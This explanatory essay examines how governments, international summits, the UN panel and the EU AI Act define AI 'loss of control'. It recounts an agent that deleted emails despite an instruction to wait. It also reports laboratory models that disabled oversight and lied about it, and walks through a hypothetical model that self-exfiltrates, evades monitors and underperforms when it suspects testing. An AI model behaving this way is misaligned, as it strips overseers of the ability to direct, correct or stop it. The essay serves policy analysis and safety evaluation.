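# How governments understand and define loss of control and other frontier AI risks

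## What loss of control means and why governments need a definition

Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer direct, oversee or stop an AI system. The phrase now appears in a Californian statute, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and the safety policies of several AI companies. Most of these texts concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, such as drafting contracts and debugging programs, unlike narrow systems that only rank search results or play chess. Control becomes a more pressing concern with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps of a task with little human direction, because they can send messages or delete files themselves, whereas a chatbot only gives a person an answer, which that person may ignore.

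An incident from February 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had let an open-source agent named OpenClaw sort a low-stakes test inbox for weeks, and it had done well. She then connected it to her primary inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended the program. She said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses its record of a long session, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

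For a while Yue could neither direct nor stop the agent, so in the everyday sense she lost control of it. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry from an automated monitor at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies the episode as a malfunction that harmed property. The entry does not represent an official OECD view.

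It is less clear that the agent was misaligned. Misalignment is a system's tendency to pursue goals or behave in ways its developers or users did not intend, and one lapse after a dropped instruction is weak evidence of a tendency. Researchers who worry about misalignment have in mind a system that conceals what it has done, or resists shutdown, so that it can keep pursuing its goal. Even then, people may not have lost control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned one under control.

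### Misuse, malfunction and weapons

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, distinguishes malicious use, in which a human directs the AI as a tool, from loss of control, in which the system acts outside human direction. Misuse requires a person who intends the harm, such as a fraudster who uses a model to write convincing phishing emails and remains in control of it. But misuse can also lead to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, describes a person who deliberately instructs a capable system to resist interference and ignore later requests.

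Ordinary malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control. The first edition of Bengio and colleagues' report and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) both place loss of control in the chapter on malfunctions, alongside invented legal citations and faulty code. Their glossary defines a malfunction as any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. Loss of control is therefore one kind of malfunction, and the difficulty is saying which. Bengio and colleagues answer that a system would need substantially greater capabilities than present ones and would have to use them to undermine oversight. Yue's agent did nothing so sophisticated, and she could still end the program at the host computer. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) are less sure that the two can be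 separated so neatly. They argue that a plain malfunction, without any misalignment, could also set off a loss of control once AI systems have enough access and authority in critical places.

Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons also speak of human control, but they are asking whether a person decides to use force. A missile that selects its own target as its commanders planned leaves little to human judgement, but nobody has lost control of it in the sense that AI researchers mean. Stix and colleagues found defence documents in which loss of control means an adversary taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon, and others in which it means stolen information or a near miss in air combat. For aviation authorities, it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. An official who comes to AI from one of these fields already has a definition of loss of control that is probably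 wrong for AI.

### The wording of 2025 and of 2026

The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as hypothetical future scenarios in which at least one general-purpose AI system runs "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the 96 experts who contributed to it, and 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The February 2026 edition keeps the first half of the definition but changes the second half to say that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

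The change moves the test from whether people can see a way to regain control to how difficult or damaging regaining it would be. Suppose an AI system has spread through the software of a country's banks and power stations, and engineers could remove it by shutting all of them down for a month. Under the 2025 wording, it is doubtful that this counts as loss of control, because the way to regain it is clear. Under the 2026 wording it does count, because the shutdown would be ruinous. A different agent might baffle its operators on Monday, then be stopped by a technician on Thursday with an easy fix. That case fits the 2025 wording on Monday but never fits the 2026 wording. Nobody could have known on Monday that the fix would be easy, which makes the 2026 definition awkward for officials who may have to apply it in an emergency.

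Neither wording covers the incident with Yue's inbox, since she had an easy and obvious remedy. Neither covers a stolen model that the thieves run for themselves, because "anyone" includes the thieves. Neither requires harm. Bengio drew a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet; an AI system could escape in the same way and do limited damage. Bengio and colleagues also left the old wording in their glossary, and they do not say how costly "extremely costly" is or who must bear the cost.

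The narrower focus of 2026 also makes passive loss of control less prominent. In this version of the risk, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, out of trust or because their competitors do the same, without any system resisting them. Bengio described both the passive and active kinds before concentrating on the active one. Bengio and colleagues give the passive kind a footnote and a glossary entry, and discuss similar scenarios in a section on human autonomy. The headline definition offers little to a government that is mainly worried about civil servants approving whatever the software recommends.

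### Capabilities and their use

In the 2025 account, active loss of control requires that AI systems have capabilities that let them undermine human control, and that some system actually use them to do so. Bengio listed ten candidate capabilities, including deception, persuasion, self-replication and offensive hacking, and added that nobody knows which combination would suffice. Experts agreed at the time that existing systems fell short. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported early signs in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. They still judged that the agents of 2025 could not work alone for long enough to escape control. That judgement dates quickly, because they also noted that the length of task an agent could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

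A system might use such capabilities against the people in charge of it because someone instructed it to. The more common worry is misalignment, which can arise in training without anyone wanting it. Bengio describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to pick up the coin. In another experiment, human raters working under time pressure gave poor feedback on text summaries, and the system came to produce summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with fake quotations.

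There is also a theoretical argument that a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any goal has an incentive to escape its overseer, because most goals are harder to reach if somebody may interfere. Bengio cautioned that some of the key mathematical models behind this argument falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, and that many depend on a system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in a general-purpose model.

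The 2026 edition makes the deployment environment a separate condition, covering how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what its permissions let it do. This may be the most useful of the additions for governments, because they can regulate the environment without settling what goes on inside a model. For example, a bank supervisor can forbid a bank to let an AI agent move money unsupervised, even though the supervisor cannot inspect the agent's goals.

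Experts who accept this scheme still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The evidence is mixed. More capable systems seem better at exploiting flaws in the feedback used to train them, but training on human feedback has also made models much less prone to some unwanted behaviour, such as producing offensive outputs.

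To grade that evidence, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, all on systems available by mid-2025. They rated the case "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its laboratory results to carry over to real use. Reviewers also interpreted similar material differently. Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading models were starting to show situational awareness reliably, for instance by recognising that they were being tested. Uuk and colleagues rated the same property "weakly implausible", partly because a model may simply have memorised facts about itself. Some of this uncertainty may be permanent because researchers cannot responsibly stage a fully realistic escape.

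### What a government does with a definition

Officials have to define loss of control before that dispute ends. A policy practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called the term "poorly defined to date", and Bollinger and colleagues note that it can technically cover both a chatbot that slips past a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while gathering resources around the world. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writers never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This is clear enough, but on their account people have been losing control to varying degrees for a very long time, and a regulator needs a narrower criterion for when to act.

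Governments can use a definition to assign duties. California's frontier AI law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Without those thresholds, what happened to Yue's inbox would arguably qualify. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, has no such thresholds in its definition of loss of control. That definition lists several items, including an AI system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. The list ends with the words "so as to be harmful to humanity", and it is unclear whether they limit every item or only the last. If they limit only the last, the definition would cover what happened to Yue, and the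 Department of Energy would have to estimate the likelihood of such incidents even though they already occur.

The definition also determines when a company must report an incident. Under the Californian law, developers have 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as one such incident. Without the injury condition, one company might report every case of an agent emptying an inbox, while another might report nothing until a superintelligence appeared. Stix and colleagues worry about both false alarms that breed scepticism and early warnings that nobody recognises. But the injury condition also has a drawback, because an agent that copied itself onto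 rented servers and hurt nobody would not meet it.

Testing needs a threshold, a result at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Bengio and colleagues concede that such thresholds remain difficult to set, and that capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to know when a model has crossed one. A requirement only to test for loss of control leaves the tester to decide what to measure. Yue had in effect tested the agent for weeks, and it passed. Her trial showed that it could sort a low-stakes inbox sensibly, but not whether it would keep following an instruction to wait throughout a long session.

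Vague terms can help negotiations because they let delegations that disagree sign the same text. Suppose two governments agree to prevent loss of control of AI. One takes this to mean a system that nobody can ever bring back under control, and the other takes it to mean any agent that stops following orders. An agent in the first country then ignores its developer's instructions for a day before the developer shuts it down. The second government alleges a breach, the first replies that the agreement doesn't cover the incident, and nothing in the text proves either of them wrong.

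## How joint declarations have worded the risk, 2023 to 2026

The best-known joint declaration came from the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Delegations from 28 countries, including China, India, Kenya and the United States, and from the European Union agreed to a text that mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Ministers at the next summit, in Seoul, described the risk much more precisely. Since then, governments have mostly left it out of the texts they sign, while experts have continued to write about it in reports that governments don't have to endorse.

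### What the Bletchley signatories accepted

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) names two sources of substantial risk from frontier AI, "potential intentional misuse" and unintended "issues of control". The signatories thought the harm could be catastrophic, and that the problem arises partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control". The declaration mentions human oversight only in an earlier paragraph about AI in daily life, including housing and health care, as part of a long list of concerns that also includes privacy and bias.

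The declaration does not define "issues of control", or say who should have control and whose intent the system should follow. For example, a Kenyan hospital might use an American model to sort patients by urgency, and the developer might change the model overnight in a way the doctors dislike. The model would be doing what its developer intended, but the hospital would no longer control how its patients are sorted. Under the declaration's wording, a Kenyan official could call this an issue of control and an American official could deny that it is one.

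The surrounding clauses seem to have made the sentence easier to accept, though this is an inference from the wording, not from any delegate's account of the bargaining. The declaration lets countries classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This suited the EU, which was finishing a law that sorts AI systems by level of risk, and China, which could keep its own rules. Americans who feared heavy regulation could point to the words "pro-innovation and proportionate". India and Kenya got a paragraph on building AI capacity in developing countries and closing the development gap. On frontier risks, the governments promised only to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". It is hard to find anything in the text that any of the five would have had to refuse.

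The drawback is that governments cannot tell from the sentence when they should act. An agent that empties somebody's inbox and a superintelligence that nobody can switch off are both unintended issues of control. The sentence also leaves unclear how to classify a system that somebody has deliberately told to resist interference, which is both misuse and an issue of control.

Observers quickly noticed the declaration's limits. Fortune (2023) called it "a pretty good snapshot" of how the signatories then understood AI's promises and risks. A commenter in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, graded the wording "maybe B+" because it did not allude to AI takeover, but thought the list of signatories was very good. The British government was also modest in its claims, telling Parliament that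 the summit had agreed "an initial, mutual understanding" of frontier AI and its risks.

### The Seoul paragraph

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU replaced "issues of control" with a description of what a system might do. In paragraph 1.4 of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without "explicit human approval or permission". They also wrote of preventing the "misuse or misalignment" of highly agentic systems.

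This wording comes much closer to an operational definition, one that people can test or observe. An evaluator can check whether a model copies itself to another server without permission, but not whether it has an "issue of control". The ministers also separated capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. For example, two models may both be able to deceive their testers, but one never does so while the other does whenever it expects to gain.

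The Seoul wording also has gaps. It refers to oversight, the ability to observe and judge what a system does, but not to the ability to stop it. Summer Yue, for example, could see that her agent was deleting her emails but could not stop it from her phone. The wording would not cover a stolen model that copies itself on a thief's orders either, because the thief has given it explicit human permission.

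The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this as a commitment to "collectively agreeing on risk thresholds", which is firmer than the ministers' phrase, "with the ambition of developing proposals".

China did not sign the statement. Neither did Brazil or Ireland, although both had been at Bletchley and Ireland belongs to the EU, which signed. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China may have objected to the more exact wording, or to the statement's commitments on outside testing of models, safety institutes or human rights law, or its reason may have had nothing to do with the text. India, Kenya and the United States accepted the more exact wording, so precision alone did not drive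 governments away.

### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. Its statement has no paragraph on evading oversight, as Seoul's did, and sets no thresholds. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: trust in AI, its global governance, its effect on work, its use in the public interest, and innovation and culture. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" but did not describe a system that escapes its operators.

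Down To Earth counted 58 countries that signed the summit statement, including China. The United States and Britain did not sign. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

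The wording was settled before the leaders met in Paris. EU governments approved the statement unanimously on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, as the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records. The next day the Council's secretariat sent delegations the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025) with only a small change to the title. Much the same happened a year later in India. A revised draft from 10 February 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026), matches the text of 19 February almost word for word. Anyone who wanted a sentence on loss of control therefore had to secure it during the weeks of drafting before each summit.

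The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi does not contain the words "control", "oversight", "safety" or "risk". It comes closest to these subjects in a paragraph headed "Secure and Trusted AI". At Bletchley, governments had affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This wording appears to be adapted from the Bletchley sentence, without the references to risks and urgency. The remedies in the New Delhi paragraph include voluntary, industry-led measures and a voluntary shared library of tools and benchmarks.

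Nearly everyone could endorse the New Delhi declaration on these terms. The published list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. China, Russia and Iran are on it, as are both governments that had refused to sign in Paris. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the published list. The other 26 had agreed at Bletchley that issues of control could do catastrophic harm, but the New Delhi text does not mention those issues. Endorsing it broke no promise, because the Bletchley sentence had not committed them to anything definite.

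Speakers at the summit did discuss the risk on 20 February, the day after the date on the declaration. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a session with Yoshua Bengio, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio singled out agents that run for long periods, hold passwords and interact with each other as a growing risk that reduces human oversight. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the summit that a new UN panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026).

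### Did the summits move from safety to growth?

India's hosts would accept part of this description and defend it. New Delhi was the first of the summits in the Global South, as Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presents the change as a widening of the lens, from frontier risks and voluntary guardrails to uses of AI that bring economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. (It also counts Paris among the summits that dwelt on frontier risks, which the themes of the Paris statement hardly support.)

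There are substantive reasons to widen the agenda to include development. The UN's scientific panel on AI later cited a count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. About three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters is in the United States. A government with no frontier developer, few testers and little computing power may reasonably wonder what it could do about a model that deceives its evaluators in another country. Some development work also improves safety. The panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, so paying for better data in those languages reduces that risk.

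Critics reply that governments can widen the agenda without dropping the old one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to give more attention to security risks. The Seoul statement is the critics' best evidence. Its ministers treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as three related priorities, wrote about small businesses and digital literacy, and also included a paragraph on systems that evade oversight. The New Delhi text could have included a similar paragraph without leaving anything else out.

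Governments wrote about growth from the start, but after Seoul they largely stopped writing about the risks. The Bletchley Declaration began with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and the Seoul statement gave innovation its own section. As a rough measure of the change, the word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, 22 times in the Seoul statement and not at all in the New Delhi text. The texts differ in length, but not by nearly enough to explain that absence. The word appears four times in the statement that ministers of the G20, the group of major economies, issued in September 2026, twice in connection with supply chains.

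### Geneva: oversight as a human right

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. That consensus had broken by February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 for the panel, with the United States and Paraguay against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, and China, Russia and European allies of the United States in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026).

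Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated declaration. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Loss of control is not among them, though IT-Online reported that the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had called for "meaningful human oversight", a phrase the ministers in Seoul had also used.

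The organisers put human oversight on the agenda under human rights, alongside transparency and accountability, rather than under the separate theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI (Digital Watch, *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). The placement was unfortunate because governments disagree on human rights, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars' analysis of the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights explicitly, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, the UN's large bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. The theme that ran through the statements was access to AI technology, which the scholars consider the most likely to produce commitments. They found very little about where governments might deal with AI as a danger to peace or security.

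The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was blunter than the delegates. In the preliminary report it presented in Geneva, the panel wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking", and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. It also used "control" in the sense that would matter to the Kenyan hospital, warning that countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services may get access to AI while "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". A delegate who came away from the report worried about loss of control could have only this second sense in mind.

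The panel's announcement of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to a breach that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable either.

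The panel's definition does not include the condition in Bengio's other report, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignores its operators for an afternoon before it is shut down could therefore meet the panel's definition but would fall well short of the report's. No government has adopted either definition. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and its preliminary report carries a disclaimer that nothing in it represents the official view of any government or of the UN.

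### Chapel Hill and the appeal to sovereignty

Nearly three weeks before that brief, but after the breach, the US Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted the G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The ministers' statement, issued on 2 September, does not mention human control or oversight of AI. The ministers want AI to be "secure and trustworthy", and they affirm that consumers will decide which models best meet their needs "through free market competition". Competition may well reward a model that is better at tasks such as drafting emails, but it is less obvious how customers would find out that a model behaves differently when it detects no sign of testing.

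"We had all 20 countries agree," said Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as quoted in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). China's agreement was more than politeness, because at the same time it objected to parts of a separate statement by G20 finance ministers, on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

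Alongside the statement, the ministers endorsed an American initiative, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). Under these principles, a government should first apply its existing rules for each sector, such as banking or transport, and write new ones only for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". When it weighs a rule, it should consider the opportunity cost of adopting a technology late or not at all. The ministers also allow for updating old rules, mention a balance of risks and opportunities, and want governments to apply the principles flexibly. Their wording is therefore milder than the call to refrain from regulation that hinders innovation described in Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*.

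Sector rules suit many AI risks, such as an agent that moves a bank's money unsupervised. They suit loss of control less well, because if a general-purpose agent starts in a logistics firm and copies itself onto a hospital's servers, neither sector's regulator is responsible for it. A government that wanted to act could argue that this is a novel consideration, and the principles would allow it. But the government would have to make that case publicly, probably against opposition from its own industry, and without any agreed wording to cite.

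The ministers also call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. The Bletchley signatories had already deferred to national circumstances, and the New Delhi signatories wrote of "respecting national sovereignty", but the emphasis in Chapel Hill is new. At Bletchley, the signatories considered many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and therefore best addressed through cooperation. A year before Chapel Hill, under South Africa's presidency, the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) from an AI task force in Cape Town backed multilateral cooperation and global AI governance with a real part for developing countries. A chair's statement does not need every member's agreement, so some of the contrast comes from the format and some from the change of host.

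American officials had been preparing the argument for months. In a June speech, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented "innovation sovereignty" as the alternative to building every layer of the technology at home, and said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported the speech as a rejection of a global framework. Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) reported that Beijing asked for equal AI sovereignty in July, and that Chinese experts explained that AI should not become a tool for attacking, controlling or suppressing other countries. Washington, then, uses sovereignty as a reason to keep international rules away from its companies, while Beijing uses it as protection against American power. Both could sign the sentence on sovereignty, as they had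 signed the one about issues of control.

The principle of sovereignty suits this risk poorly. The UN panel warned in its September announcement that a local failure of AI agents could spread across national borders. If an agent escapes from a company in one country and runs on rented servers in four others, each of the five governments has the sovereign right to set its own policy, but none can shut the agent down everywhere.

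## The European Union's legal definition

The EU copied the Bletchley phrase about "issues of control" into the AI Act, its general law on AI, which took effect in August 2024. A code of practice added a definition of loss of control in July 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the Act against companies that build AI models.

### From a recital to a mandatory list

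The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, has 68 entries, but none for loss of control. The closest is systemic risk, in point 65. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale from the model to products that other businesses build on it.

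Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. Suppose that only the two most advanced models can copy themselves to another server today, and that a hundred cheap ones can in three years. The risk would then be more widespread, but under a literal reading of the definition it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The Act also has a cruder test, which presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

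The link between systemic risk and control appears in a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law that guides interpretation but imposes no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks that "international approaches" had identified so far. One item copies the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control word for word, and another covers models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists a model's autonomy and access to tools as factors that influence the risk. A company reading this in 2024 could have learned that the EU was concerned about control, but not what to test.

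The Act left such details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* over nine months. The chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four systemic risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must address: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An article on the Code by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

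### What the wording covers

The Code defines loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough. For example, an engineer who can shut down a model but can no longer get it to follow instructions has lost control in this sense.

The definition does not require the loss to be permanent. Stix and colleagues identify this as a main difference from the International AI Safety Report, whose definition depends on whether people can regain control. The Code mentions irreversibility only as a characteristic that may contribute to a systemic risk, not as an essential one. The Code's definition is therefore much easier to meet than the Report's, even though Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the working groups behind the chapter.

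Taken alone, the words would cover the Summer Yue incident, since she could not reliably direct her agent. But the Code's list is to be interpreted, in case of doubt, in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the deletion of 200 emails had no significant impact on the EU market. The definition also refers to a model, whereas Yue was using an agent that others had built on one. The European Commission maintains that the Act's rules for models and for systems both apply to agents. However, Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act recognises systemic risk in the model but deals with it poorly in the finished system, which may escape meaningful oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's predefined high-risk categories.

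The definition is less clear for models that anyone can download. Once thousands of people have a copy, neither the developer nor anyone else can shut the model down. The drafters presumably did not mean to count this as loss of control, since every open release would then qualify. The Code treats a company's release strategy as a possible source of systemic risk and leaves the company to assess it.

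The definition then lists what the risk "may emerge" from, starting with misalignment "with human intent or values". Intent and values can conflict. For example, if a lender wants a model to frighten debtors with illegal threats and it does, the model is aligned with the lender's intent but not with values such as respect for fundamental rights. The lender is still in control, so misaligned values are an odd source of loss of control risk.

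The Code elsewhere defines self-reasoning as a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, including whether it is being evaluated. It defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", and gives the example of a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. A chatbot that invents one legal citation would not qualify, because a single error is not systematic.

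Self-replication is a model making working copies of itself, which matters for control because shutting down one copy leaves the others running. Self-improvement is a model increasing its own abilities, which makes earlier test results out of date. The final item on the list, "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", extends this to building other models. Self-improvement and this final item together cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little human involvement.

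Resistance to goal modification would include a model sabotaging its own retraining. The Code's longer list of risk sources uses the narrower phrase "harmful resistance", which leaves out cases such as a stolen model refusing to let the thieves retrain it for fraud. Power-seeking means gathering resources or access beyond what a task needs, such as an agent giving itself administrator rights to book a meeting room. The Code does not define the term, and the list puts it in quotation marks.

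The list mostly leaves out passive loss of control. For example, a civil servant who approves whatever the software recommends has not lost control under this definition, because they could still overrule it.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a company in Rotterdam that has signed the Code trains a model called Heron, using more than 10^25 operations. Heron can run a software project for a week without help. The company first writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risk and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

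The company then identifies the risks Heron poses. It may rule out most risks, but it must treat the four specified ones as identified from the start. It writes scenarios for each identified risk. In one, Heron reads in an engineer's messages that she will retrain it on Friday, and copies itself to a rented server on Thursday night. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios, so a company that thinks of fewer could still comply.

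Next come the tiers, which are levels of risk that the company defines in advance. They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and Heron must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company might choose these:

- Tier 1: Heron can copy itself to another server when told exactly how.
- Tier 2: Heron can find the passwords and set up a working copy without help, in at least one of 20 attempts.
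- Tier 3: Heron can do the same without the company's monitoring software noticing.

A company must use tiers for loss of control, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

Testers now try to find the full extent of Heron's abilities. They must use methods that reduce the chance of the model hiding its abilities, and should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code, 20 business days counts as enough time for most evaluations. Independent external testers must also evaluate Heron, unless the company searches early and finds nobody qualified, or Heron is no riskier than a model that has already been through the process.

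Heron sets up a working copy in three of its 20 attempts, and the monitors catch it each time, which puts it in tier 2. But in two of the runs, its reasoning also said that the server looked fake. Heron may be unable to evade the monitors, or it may not have tried because it appeared to be a test. The testers build a more convincing server and start again.

The company uses those results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and may express these estimates in words such as "unlikely" and "critical". It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must withhold or restrict Heron, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. It could isolate Heron from the internet during development, deny it access to passwords, and have a second model read its reasoning.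 By the time Heron goes on sale, the AI Office should have a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning.

Two months later, a customer finds an unauthorised copy of Heron on its own servers. The Code gives the company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches expressly include self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of secure storage. The reporting period starts when the company learns that Heron was involved. The company would have two days if the copy had caused a serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, and ten days if it had caused a death. After the initial report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

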